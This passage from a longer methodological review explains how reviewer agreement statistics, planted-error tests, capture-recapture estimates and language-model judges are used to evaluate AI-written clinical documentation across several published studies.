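An ICC can describe the reliability of one reviewer's score or of several reviewers' average score. The average is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the ICC for one reviewer is r, the ICC for the average of k reviewers is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if the ICC for one reviewer is 0.49, the ICC for the average of two is 0.66, although neither reviewer has become more reliable.

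This explains why *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.867, which it calls strong, but an alpha of only 0.575. The paper introduced PDSQI-9, a rating form that a team from the University of Wisconsin, the software company Epic and other institutions adapted from the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument to cover faults typical of AI-written summaries. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of summaries that three language models wrote from the earlier notes of 200 patients.

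The ICC describes the reliability of the average score of five physicians. Working backward through the formula gives about 0.57 for one physician, almost the same as alpha. A hospital that asks one physician to rate each summary should therefore expect this lower reliability.

Agreement also varied greatly among the items on the form. Alpha was 0.765 for whether a summary had appropriate citations and 0.663 for succinctness, but 0.421 for thoroughness and 0.394 for accuracy, the items closest to omissions and unsupported claims. It was only 0.146 for comprehensibility, because the models nearly always wrote clearly and there were few differences between summaries for the physicians to agree about.

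The summaries varied more in other respects because the team had told the models to leave things out of some of them or invent things. The resulting wide range of quality makes it easier for reviewers to agree on which summaries are better. The same physicians would probably agree less about ordinary drafts from one product.

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) describes a study with far more reviewers per document. Thirty-one clinicians from hospitals and general practices around Ghent, Belgium, 29 of them physicians, each checked GPT-4o's summaries of the same 30 Dutch discharge letters, which were altered versions of real ones. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, such as whether a requested section was present, and 33 about whether the content was correct and complete. They also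 graded each summary from "very bad" to "very good".

On the median layout question, 30 of the 31 clinicians gave the same answer, compared with 26 (83.9 percent) on the median content question. Two clinicians picked at random would agree on such a content question only about 72 percent of the time, because each of the 26 disagrees with each of the other 5. For questions about the content of the medication section, median consensus was 69.4 percent, so a random pair would agree about 56 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected if both answered at random.

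The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, while the ICC for all questions together was 0.945. Averaging alone accounts for nearly all of this gap, since an ICC of 0.945 for the average of 31 clinicians corresponds to 0.36 for one. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the high proportion of "yes" answers, especially about layout, which lowers kappa. For content questions alone, the ICC of 0.908 corresponds to 0.24 for one clinician, the same as the Fleiss' kappa for whether the clinicians judged an item correct.

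The team also concludes that the clinicians had similar overall impressions, because the ICC for the overall grade was 0.776. If this figure is also for the average of 31 people, the ICC for one clinician is only about 0.10. The average grade would then be fairly reliable, but one clinician's grade would be a poor predictor of another's.

Two more studies used ICCs for reviewers' averaged scores. In *Evaluation Framework of Large Language Models in Medical Documentation* (2024), four medical experts scored 33 emergency department records that a Korean language model had written during a prompt-writing contest. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026), Ye, Qi and colleagues had two junior and two senior laboratory physicians score the models' interpretations of 100 blood count reports, and calculated ICCs separately for each pair. The last column of the table shows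 the result of applying the formula to each published figure.

| What the reviewers scored | Reviewers in the average | Published ICC | Approximate ICC for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9, all items | 5 | 0.867 | 0.57 |
| PDSQI-9, accuracy | 5 | 0.791 | 0.43 |
| Ghent, content questions | 31 | 0.908 | 0.24 |
| Ghent, overall grade | 31 | 0.776 | 0.10 |
| Emergency records, clinical validity | 4 | 0.887 | 0.66 |
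| Emergency records, accuracy | 4 | 0.755 | 0.44 |
| Blood counts, safety of Grok 4's answers, senior physicians | 2 | 0.825 | 0.70 |
| Blood counts, clarity of GPT-5's answers, junior physicians | 2 | 0.602 | 0.43 |

The Ghent content questions rank first by published ICC but second to last by the figure for one reviewer. The last column is only a rough guide to which reviewers agreed best, because the studies used different questions and scales, but it is much better than the published figures.

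### Marks checked against a record

Physicians can agree very closely when they have a narrow question and a record to check the answer against. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, asked seven language models to diagnose 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms, four times each. Two pairs of physicians separately compared all 1,876 answers with the medical records and looked for fabricated information, such as symptoms or test results that the records did not contain. The pairs disagreed on 81 answers, giving a kappa of 0.906.

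The kappa was higher because fabrications were common, appearing in 685 answers (37 percent) in the final count. If only 5 percent of the answers had contained fabrications, the same 81 disagreements would have produced a kappa of about 0.55. The physicians also judged each answer as a whole, so if one pair noticed an invented fever and the other an invented scan in the same answer, that would count as agreement. Because each judgment came from two physicians working together, the kappa probably overstates how well two individual physicians would agree.

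Even so, 81 disputes over fabrications in 1,876 answers is low, probably in large part because the definition required reviewers to decide only whether the record contained the information. Two senior gastroenterologists also sorted 928 wrong diagnoses by cause, such as a lack of knowledge or a misread clue, and disagreed on 77, or 8 percent, about twice the rate for fabrications. They had to infer why a model went wrong, which they could not confirm from the record.

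Researchers can also find perfect agreement without learning anything about their reviewers. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested software that writes reports of rare cases for publication. In 30 assessments, a clinician and a model judge each decided whether a report contained any hallucination, and neither ever found one. The paper reports an exact agreement of 1.00 and correctly notes that kappa and the ICC are undefined. Chance agreement is also 100 percent, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. AC1 would be 1.

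The clinician and the model would have produced the same 30 pairs if neither had looked for hallucinations. The reports may have contained none, but we can't tell from this result whether the two would agree about a hallucination if there were one. To test that, the team would have to include some reports with known errors.

The four radiologists who marked errors in AI-written chest X-ray reports for Liu and colleagues also rated each report from 1 to 5 for completeness, factual accuracy and overall quality. The study reports their agreement as 0.54, an average of three kinds of correlation. Correlation measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together, so this figure does not mean that the radiologists agreed on 54 percent of the reports. If one radiologist always scored one point below another, their scores would correlate perfectly but never match.

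The correlation between two radiologists' ratings averaged 0.56 for completeness and 0.52 for factual accuracy. One pair, an American and an Indian radiologist, had both the highest correlation (0.66, for completeness) and the lowest (0.46, for factual accuracy). They seem to have agreed more about what a report should include than about whether its statements were right, but with only six pairs, this could be chance. These figures cover only the ratings, so they don't show how often two radiologists marked the same error.

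### Raising agreement, and what it costs

Clearer definitions are the easiest way to raise agreement, because a team writes them only once. In the Ghent study, clinicians disagreed about medication partly because they interpreted the model's instruction to "show temporary medication" differently. In one summary, GPT-4o described vitamin D as unchanged, although the letter listed it on admission and not at discharge. Some clinicians called this a hallucination and others accepted it. A rule for drugs missing from the discharge list would have settled the question before marking began. The team later held workshops to improve the wording.

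Good definitions still take expert time. Nine people, including three physicians, developed PDSQI-9 over three rounds. In the last round, three senior physicians tried out the form, and the team revised it until they agreed on the wording. A narrow definition raises agreement partly because it excludes errors that are hard to judge. The definition used by Yang and colleagues counts an invented test result as a hallucination, but it is less clear whether it counts an exaggeration of a real result.

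Practice cases show whether reviewers understand the definitions. For PDSQI-9, the senior physicians first scored three example summaries, which the team used in a live training session. The reviewers then had several days to practice and raise disagreements, and scored three more examples independently before the main evaluation began. A junior physician took a median of 10.9 minutes per evaluation, including reading the patient's notes. At that rate, the 779 evaluations would have taken about 140 hours, so the training was a small part of the total time.

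The four physicians in the blood count study calibrated their scoring on 20 practice reports, repeating the exercise until they reached a consensus and a kappa of at least 0.7. They then gave 9,000 ratings each. Their agreement still varied, with ICCs for the averages of two physicians ranging from 0.602 to 0.825, and they agreed more about DeepSeek R1's answers than about GPT-5's.

A kappa from 20 reports is weak evidence of agreement. If each report required one yes-or-no decision and errors were common, a kappa of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 1. Reviewers who repeat the exercise until they pass may also pass partly by luck. If they reuse the same reports, they may remember the answers they settled on. Using new reports for each attempt would keep them from relying on memory, but someone has to prepare those reports.

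Calibration can also teach reviewers to make the same mistake. If a trainer tells everyone to accept any finding that is normal for such a patient, they will all accept the report's claim that the caller had a soft abdomen. Kappa would rise even though the reviewers missed every invented normal examination. Practice reports with planted errors, such as those RadMatch's developers wrote, can test whether reviewers are right as well as whether they agree.

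Adjudication produces a single answer but does not improve agreement between the original reviewers. It needs at least two reviewers per report, and often a senior colleague to settle disputes. It can also hide how many disputes there were. Chu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the judgments made before adjudication. At least two experts checked each of 632 cases in which a model had reduced a published case report to a list of facts, and they agreed on 94 percent. In the next stage, they agreed on 87 percent of 602 labels describing how rare or unusual a case was, which leaves about 78 disputes. The team excluded only 18 cases, so at least 60 of the disputed labels remained. A reader who saw only the final count would think the reviewers had rarely disagreed.

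### Noise or medical judgment

Calibration and adjudication make sense if disagreement is mostly noise, meaning there is one right answer and reviewers miss it because they are tired, hurried or unsure of the rules. But if competent physicians sometimes reach different conclusions from the same facts, forcing them to agree discards useful information.

There is good evidence that physicians score somewhat inconsistently. The four experts who scored the emergency records scored the same records again a month later, and the panel's average scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.776. Single experts were probably less consistent than the average of four. The first scoring took place during the contest, where time was short, so the scores might have been steadier in a calmer setting. But if physicians do not fully agree with their own earlier scores, some of their disagreement with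 one another must also come from inconsistency.

Noise cannot fully explain why reviewers disagree, as the invented telephone call shows. A reviewer who doesn't mark the soft abdomen as unsupported has probably forgotten that the visit took place by telephone, and would accept the mark when reminded. But reviewers who disagree about the impression of a urinary infection may both have read carefully and differ over how much inference to allow. The same is true of the dispute over leg swelling and edema that Kim and colleagues reproduce. A written rule can settle these differences in judgment, although the choice of rule is partly arbitrary.

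The invented panel split on whether to scan the caller if her infection had returned within two weeks, with four low ratings and five high ones. No rule about evidence would settle this, because panel members could have had the same facts and still disagreed about how to weigh radiation against a missed kidney stone. NOHARM's published agreement figure excludes actions classed as uncertain, so it doesn't show how often its raters split like this.

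Researchers can separate the two kinds of disagreement by showing reviewers each other's marks. In the worked example, 20 sentences had only one mark. Suppose that, for 14 of these, the physician who had left the sentence unmarked looked again and agreed that it was an error. Positive agreement would rise from 50 to 89 percent, and the remaining six sentences would be the real disagreements. Reviewers must be free to keep their opinions, as they are in a RAND/UCLA meeting, because a junior physician may give way to a senior one without being persuaded.

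When a source record can settle a mark, disagreement between reviewers is mostly an error to correct with better rules or a second reading. The low kappa between the Ghent clinicians is a reason to distrust a single reviewer's marks there, and is weak evidence that the clinicians differed in medical philosophy. Reviewers will probably still disagree somewhat about severity and unnecessary interventions, however well they prepare. Averaging their ratings would then produce a middling score that might not represent anyone's opinion, and a majority vote would make a five-to-four split look settled. A study can instead report the split, as the RAND/UCLA method does when a panel disagrees.

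## What reviewers miss and what the record cannot show

Reviewers who agree closely can still miss the same errors. To measure how much they miss, researchers need reports whose errors they already know, and the surest way to get such reports is to insert errors deliberately.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Biro and colleagues, who counted the errors of two commercial scribes, also ran an experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes it. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained wrong facts or harmful omissions. The team checked whether each physician's edits addressed the error before "sending" the reply.

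The average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one of the 20 caught all four. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with each error. Yet 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use. Part of the difficulty is that most of the drafts were sound, and a reviewer who has just approved several good replies has little reason to suspect the next one. If errors are rarer in practice than four in 18, they may be even harder to catch. But four errors are a small sample, and a different four could have given quite a different miss rate.

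Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes two more experiments. In one, junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and detected only 15.8 percent of the hallucinations. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and they did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The other was a randomized trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. Physicians who received flawed advice from a language model were accurate 76 percent of the time, against 90 percent in the control group. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the training helped, but it did not eliminate the bias.

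Researchers can also study the errors that a model makes by itself. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a pediatric emergency department that randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-generated drafts. Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions from those drafts but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

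The numbers are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. A clinician who has just treated the child probably notices an invented detail more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, which reads like ordinary medical prose and replaces the abbreviation that would reveal the error. In the Kenyan record review, a model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". That error is obvious, but many other wrong expansions would not be.

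The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts and still left 16 wrong abbreviations in place, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a physician caught. The editing rates in the Davis pilot have the same limitation. However, the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. With so few records, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 3 percent.

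| Errors | Who checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | 33% |
| Hallucinations in GPT-4o's medical information | Junior clinicians | 15.8% |
| Unsupported additions to discharge drafts | Emergency clinicians | 82% |
| Wrong abbreviations in discharge drafts | Emergency clinicians | 27% |

Physicians catch some types of error much more often than others, so a single detection rate would mean little. The two figures from the discharge trial are also probably too high, because the 22 errors include only those the researchers noticed and leave out any subtle enough to escape both them and the clinicians.

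Planted errors avoid that problem, but how realistic they are depends on who writes them. The radiologists who checked RadMatch's planted errors thought most of them clinically insignificant. The detection rate can therefore be too low if reviewers notice some errors but don't mark them because they seem trivial. It can also be too high if the errors are cruder than a model's own, or if reviewers suspect a test and read more carefully than usual.

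### Estimating the errors that neither reviewer marked

Most studies don't plant errors, but if two reviewers check the same reports independently, the overlap between their marks can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again.

Take the two physicians who each marked 20 of 1,000 sentences, with 10 in common. The second physician marked 10 of the 20 errors that the first had found, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. She found 20, so there should be about 40 altogether. Between them the physicians marked 30 different sentences, which leaves about 10 errors that neither saw. In general:

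- Estimated total = first reviewer's marks × second reviewer's marks ÷ shared marks
- Estimated unseen errors = marks by the first alone × marks by the second alone ÷ shared marks

With so few marks, the estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. The 95 percent range for the total is about 30 to 50.

The method assumes that every mark identifies a real error. Suppose the physicians reconsider the 20 sentences that only one of them marked and decide that six are not errors, three from each physician. Each then has 17 marks, still with 10 in common. The estimated total falls from 40 to 29, and the number of unseen errors from 10 to 5. A study that applies the formula before the physicians resolve their disagreements will count some differences of opinion as evidence of unseen errors.

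It also assumes that the reviewers err independently, so that an error one of them misses is no harder for the other to catch. This usually fails, because some errors are hard for everybody. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical reviewers checking reports with 22 errors of each type, assuming each reviewer catches the same share of each type as the clinicians in the discharge trial did.

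| | Unsupported additions | Wrong abbreviations | Both types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Each reviewer marks | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Both mark | 14.7 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| Neither marks | 0.7 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Unseen errors, by the formula | 0.7 | 11.6 | 3.6 |

For the two types together, the formula estimates fewer than four unseen errors when there are more than 12. Both reviewers find the easy errors, so their marks overlap heavily, and under the formula heavy overlap implies that they missed little. Calculating each type separately gives the right answer here, but only because the example makes all errors of one type equally hard to find, whereas real abbreviations vary in difficulty.

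Training that teaches both reviewers the same mistake also makes the estimate too low. The estimate can be too high when one reviewer concentrates on the history and the other on the plan, because their marks then overlap too little. If both reviewers read everything and have withdrawn their mistaken marks, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

The two clinicians who tested CARE marked 27 and 31 omissions in the visit summaries, 21 of them in common. The capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 40, including three that neither marked. That small number is little reassurance, because both clinicians had to label every transcript sentence and so can hardly have overlooked one. They must have differed mostly about what was important, and the formula does not account for that kind of disagreement.

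### Reading the notes or seeing the patient

All these methods treat the source record as complete. This is a problem when a report gives advice about a patient, because the record contains only what somebody asked, noticed and wrote down. If the caller had tenderness over her kidney, nobody would have discovered it by telephone. A reviewer with the transcript would then approve the impression of an uncomplicated infection because it matches the record, even though it is wrong.

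*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of review at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient and wrote a plan, then wrote a second version after a language model commented on the first. Neither version affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and afterward judged both plans without knowing which was which.

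The health workers liked the model's comments and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, but the on-site physicians saw little improvement. In the 450 cases with usable ratings, the physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original plans, and AI assistance lowered that by 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38.3 percent, and the share that lacked needed instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1 percent. But tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, and the share of plans with a wrong or unnecessary drug stayed at about 21 percent.

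Three academic physicians with postgraduate training in family medicine also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two physicians reviewing each plan. They worked from the test results and the written notes, including the on-site physician's notes. The table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients. Changes are in percentage points.

| | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
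|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with AI assistance | −15.8 | −3.6 (could be chance) |
| Original plans with a risk of long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change with AI assistance | −8.4 | −6.5 (could be chance) |
| Change in how often the plan was the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 (could be chance) |

The team chose these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. That explains why the on-site physicians' error rate is so high in this group. It also makes their lukewarm opinion of the AI-assisted plans more surprising, since unusually bad original plans should, if anything, have made the AI-assisted ones look better.

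Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academics expected larger health gains from this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risk. The on-site physicians may instead have thought that the treatment would not work for these patients, or was unrelated to why they came. Both explanations fit the ratings, and rereading the notes could not settle the question, because charts seldom record whether a patient is willing to take a daily pill for years.

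Physicians who see the patient can also be wrong. The team offered patients with suitable symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them. Based on the published rates, the on-site physicians had not ordered a test for about 12 of the 15 patients whose urine results pointed to infection, or for about 45 of the 49 with anemia. These test results provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, and by that standard the model's advice had mixed effects. With its advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions did not change significantly.

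The on-site physicians also tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. Until late February 2025, they always saw the original plan first because of a software error. This would have favored the AI-assisted plan, so the team excluded those ratings. Any study in which reviewers compare two reports needs to randomize the order for the same reason.

The health workers were also reviewers, since they decided which of the model's comments to accept. They reported an error by the model in 0.5 percent of encounters, but at the end of the study 56 percent of them agreed that it had made errors. The form required an explanation for every reported error, which may have discouraged reports. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the model's suggestions by whether they would bring the plan closer to the on-site physician's. The health workers followed 37 percent of the suggestions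 that would bring it closer and 34 percent of those that would take it further away, so they barely filtered the advice.

Giving the model the physician's fuller description of the patient instead of the health worker's helped only a little. Its test suggestions moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from them.

### Unsupported claims and harmful advice in Kenya

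In the Kenyan record review, physicians marked harmful recommendations in more than twice as many encounters as hallucinations, and mostly in different ones. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* gives the reviewers' reasons. Of the 50 hallucinations, 14 were misread abbreviations or drug names, eight contradicted the clinician's notes, and another eight misjudged a measurement, such as an oxygen level of 95 percent, which is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. The harmful recommendations mostly involved an unsuitable drug (54 cases) or a serious diagnosis that the model failed to raise (37), and a model can make either mistake without stating anything false about the patient.

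For the other 20 hallucinations, the reviewers' comments did not explain what was wrong, so nobody can check those marks later. This is a small reason to require an explanation with each mark, as CREOLA does.

The reviewers, 30 Kenyan physicians, attended a half-day workshop and then all passed a test of 30 practice records, scored against answers that four of the study's authors had agreed on. One reviewer read each record, and a second read a random 10 percent. Each reviewer handled between 60 and 120 records, at most 8 percent of the total, yet one of them marked 10 of the 37 recommendations judged to be major safety concerns. Because most records were read only once, it is hard to know whether that reviewer was unusually strict, was unusually alert or happened to be assigned worse records.

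A later audit of the 37 major concerns found that many were matters of judgment. In most of them, the model had failed to object to a test or treatment the clinician had already chosen, and had not proposed anything dangerous itself. This affects how to read the study's most worrying conclusion, that clinicians were much more likely to act on bad advice than on good. Harmful recommendations appeared, at least partly, in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58 percent), whereas the model's advice removed or reduced an existing risk in only 118 of the 547 records that had one (22 percent). But a clinician whose mistake the model endorsed would appear to have followed harmful advice without changing anything. The record shows what the clinician wrote before and after the model's advice, but not what the clinician would have done without it.

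Follow-up of the 115 cases found no patient who came to harm. This doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, because a dangerous recommendation can still injure nobody in so small a group.

### The Kenyan trial

The same clinic network later tested a new version of the tool in a randomized trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The tool, which used GPT-4o, read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, non-physicians who diagnose and prescribe independently, to work with or without it. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

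Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the responses that came with a red alert. They rated 49.4 percent definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4 percent mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The reviewers thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4 percent.

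The reviewers also preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, those notes had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness.

The effect on patients was much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). There was no evidence that the groups differed in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or malaria drugs wrongly.

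Reviewers can rate advice as safe even when it is unnecessary or repeats what the clinician already meant to do, so safe advice may not change a prescription. The notes may have been better because the software let clinicians copy parts of the AI's advice into the chart. A reviewer reading the chart could not easily tell copied advice from a clinician's own improved reasoning.

The prescribing results are too imprecise to show that the tool had no effect. The confidence interval for correct antibiotic use runs from 0.48 to 1.55, which is consistent with either a substantial improvement or a substantial decline. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. They report that detecting modest changes in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Few hospitals could wait for such a trial before judging a tool, which is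 one reason they rely on physicians' marks.

### When reviewing a draft helps

Physicians may still do better with AI drafts than without them. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarizes a study at a large South Korean hospital in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases manually and also edited AI-generated drafts. On a five-point scale, other physicians rated the edited notes above the manually written ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20), completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85). The six physicians wrote their own notes first and edited the drafts after an hour's break, so practice may have improved the edited notes.

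The unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, higher than the physician-edited versions. The physicians may have deleted details that readers did not need, or details that belonged in the note. The pattern resembles NOHARM's physician trial, in which physicians with AI wrote better plans than physicians without it but did worse than the best models alone.

Checking also takes time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a randomized pilot at Kyoto University Hospital where 17 physicians completed documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI-generated drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who started from scratch, though the difference could be due to chance. They took longer on referrals.

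*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, some of which radiologists read with the help of First Read, software that drafts a report from the images. Independent subspecialists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had involved the software. According to *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026), clinically significant discrepancies were 45 percent less common for CT and 31 percent less common for chest X-rays when radiologists used First Read.

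Blinded review of finished reports is a good design because it measures what remains after the radiologist has checked the draft. But Aidoc, which makes First Read, released the results itself, and the product is still investigational. Relative reductions are also hard to interpret without a baseline, since a 45 percent drop could mean 11 discrepancies per 1,000 scans instead of 20, or 110 instead of 200. If radiologists used the software more often for simple scans, the reports written with it would contain fewer discrepancies whether or not it helped.

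Independence, which the overlap formula wrongly assumes, would be valuable here. If a radiologist and the software each missed 10 percent of important findings independently, both would miss only 1 percent. A radiologist who reads the draft before looking at the scan loses some of that independence. Looking at the scan first would preserve it but take back some of the time the draft was meant to save.

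## Marking by language models

CREOLA's doctors earned £5 for each note they reviewed, and a junior physician needed about 11 minutes to score a summary on the PDSQI-9 form. A research team can afford that for a few hundred reports, but a hospital can't have physicians mark every report this carefully. Many developers and researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) cost between 0.4 and 45 cents per note.

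### Building a judge and checking it against physicians

A developer builds a judge by choosing a language model and writing instructions that define each kind of error. The judge receives the source record and the report, and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a score from 0 to 10, or a list of errors with quotations. The developer also decides how much the model may reason before answering and sets the score below which a report is flagged.

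To check the judge, physicians mark a sample of the same reports without seeing the judge's marks. Ideally two physicians mark each report, so that the team can compare the kappa between judge and physician with the kappa between the two physicians. If the sample contains known errors, the team can also calculate the detection rate (the share of flawed reports that the judge flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound reports that it flags). The team needs both rates because a judge that flagged every report would have a detection rate of 100%.

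Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, used model judges to study whether watermarks damage medical answers. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in word choice that let software recognize AI-written text. Language models explained their answers to multiple-choice medical questions, and Gemini 3 Flash marked errors in the explanations without being given the correct answers. A board-certified physician and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marked 500 of the explanations. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each kind of error.

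| Error | Judge and physician | Judge and second model |
|---|---|---|
| Confident reasoning from a false premise | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Invented medical entity, such as a nonexistent antibiotic | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Garbled language | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Misspelled medical term | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cut-off or badly formatted answer | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Patient details incompatible with the question | 0.61 | 0.62 |
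| Self-contradiction | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Misread detail from the question | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The judge and the physician agreed well about invented entities but much less about real terms used wrongly. Marking an invented drug requires knowing whether the drug exists, while marking a misused term requires deciding whether the use is wrong or merely loose. Rieff and colleagues attribute the low kappas to rare errors of style. That explanation fits the agreement between the two models, but not the agreement between the judge and the physician, which was fairly good for spelling, language and formatting. A second physician would have shown whether misused terms are hard for everybody to mark or only for the judge.

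These explanations were answers to exam questions, and none of the marks in the table were for missing content. The physician saw explanations from models and watermarks chosen to cover a wide range of error rates, so agreement might be lower on ordinary reports with few errors.

A judge seems to be less reliable when it assesses advice. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested how 14 language models answer people who hold mistaken beliefs about cancer treatment. GPT-5-mini gave each of 1,272 conversations a score out of 12 for qualities such as accuracy and safety guidance. A conversation was "Strong" if it scored at least 10 and contained no critical failure, such as promotional text for an unproven therapy, and "Weak" if it scored 5 or less or contained a critical failure.

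Two medically trained annotators scored 88 pilot conversations, and their disagreements were adjudicated. The language model judge rated 61 of the conversations Strong, compared with 42 in the adjudicated human ratings. Its rating differed from the adjudicated one in 24 conversations and was more lenient in at least 19 of them. Because most of its errors were in the same direction, averaging several answers from the same judge would probably not remove them.

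Kouzy and colleagues also report that the judge matched at least one annotator on 86.2 percent of scores. This measure is generous because the judge has two chances to match whenever the annotators disagree. For safety guidance, the annotators agreed with each other only 56.8 percent of the time, yet the judge matched at least one of them 92.0 percent of the time. The judge's kappas with the adjudicated scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.56. The team reasons that because the judge is lenient, the study's 9.8 percent rate of unsafe answers is more likely too low than too high. That is plausible, but only two of the 88 conversations were Weak after adjudication, too few to estimate how many unsafe answers the judge missed.

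### Notes with one known error

Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes to test whether judges can find omissions. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one known error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in 202. The team works at Composo, which builds evaluation software, and one of the judges it tested is Composo's own. The team has released its prompts and test notes.

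The team found material discrepancies with the transcripts in the 98 clinician-written notes from public collections of consultations, so it couldn't use the notes unchanged. The discrepancies averaged 10.7 per British note and 7.1 per American note. Physicians might have counted fewer, because a model did the checking under a strict standard and the British notes were terse by design. Even so, a judge scored against such notes could be marked wrong for correct answers.

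The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other model calls check the list, and corrected the clinician's note to match it. In a test on consultations that the team had written itself, the model found 646 of the 650 facts that the writers had listed by hand. However, it listed about 42 required facts per consultation, compared with the writers' 24, so the team built the pairs only from facts that the model classed as essential.

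Models also used a rubric to grade how much each fact mattered. Kappa was 0.66 between two models using the rubric and 0.18 between a different pair without it. Under the rubric, an error is critical if leaving it uncorrected might change what the next clinician does, or if it removes a safety net, so a missing drug allergy is always critical. The rubric also raised the share of facts that one model called critical from 51 to 64 percent. When a physician on the team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, 14 grades matched and the other six differed by one level.

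### Eight judges and an open question

The eight judge designs combined three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The team asked it once or eight times. All eight designs used the same GPT model without letting it reason before answering, as a cheap commercial system might.

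When the flaw was added or altered content, the designs scored the flawed note below the clean version in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting a tie as half a success. When the flaw was an omission, the figure, counted the same way, was 50 to 63 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. The best design gave the note with the omission a lower score in only 43 percent of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41 percent.

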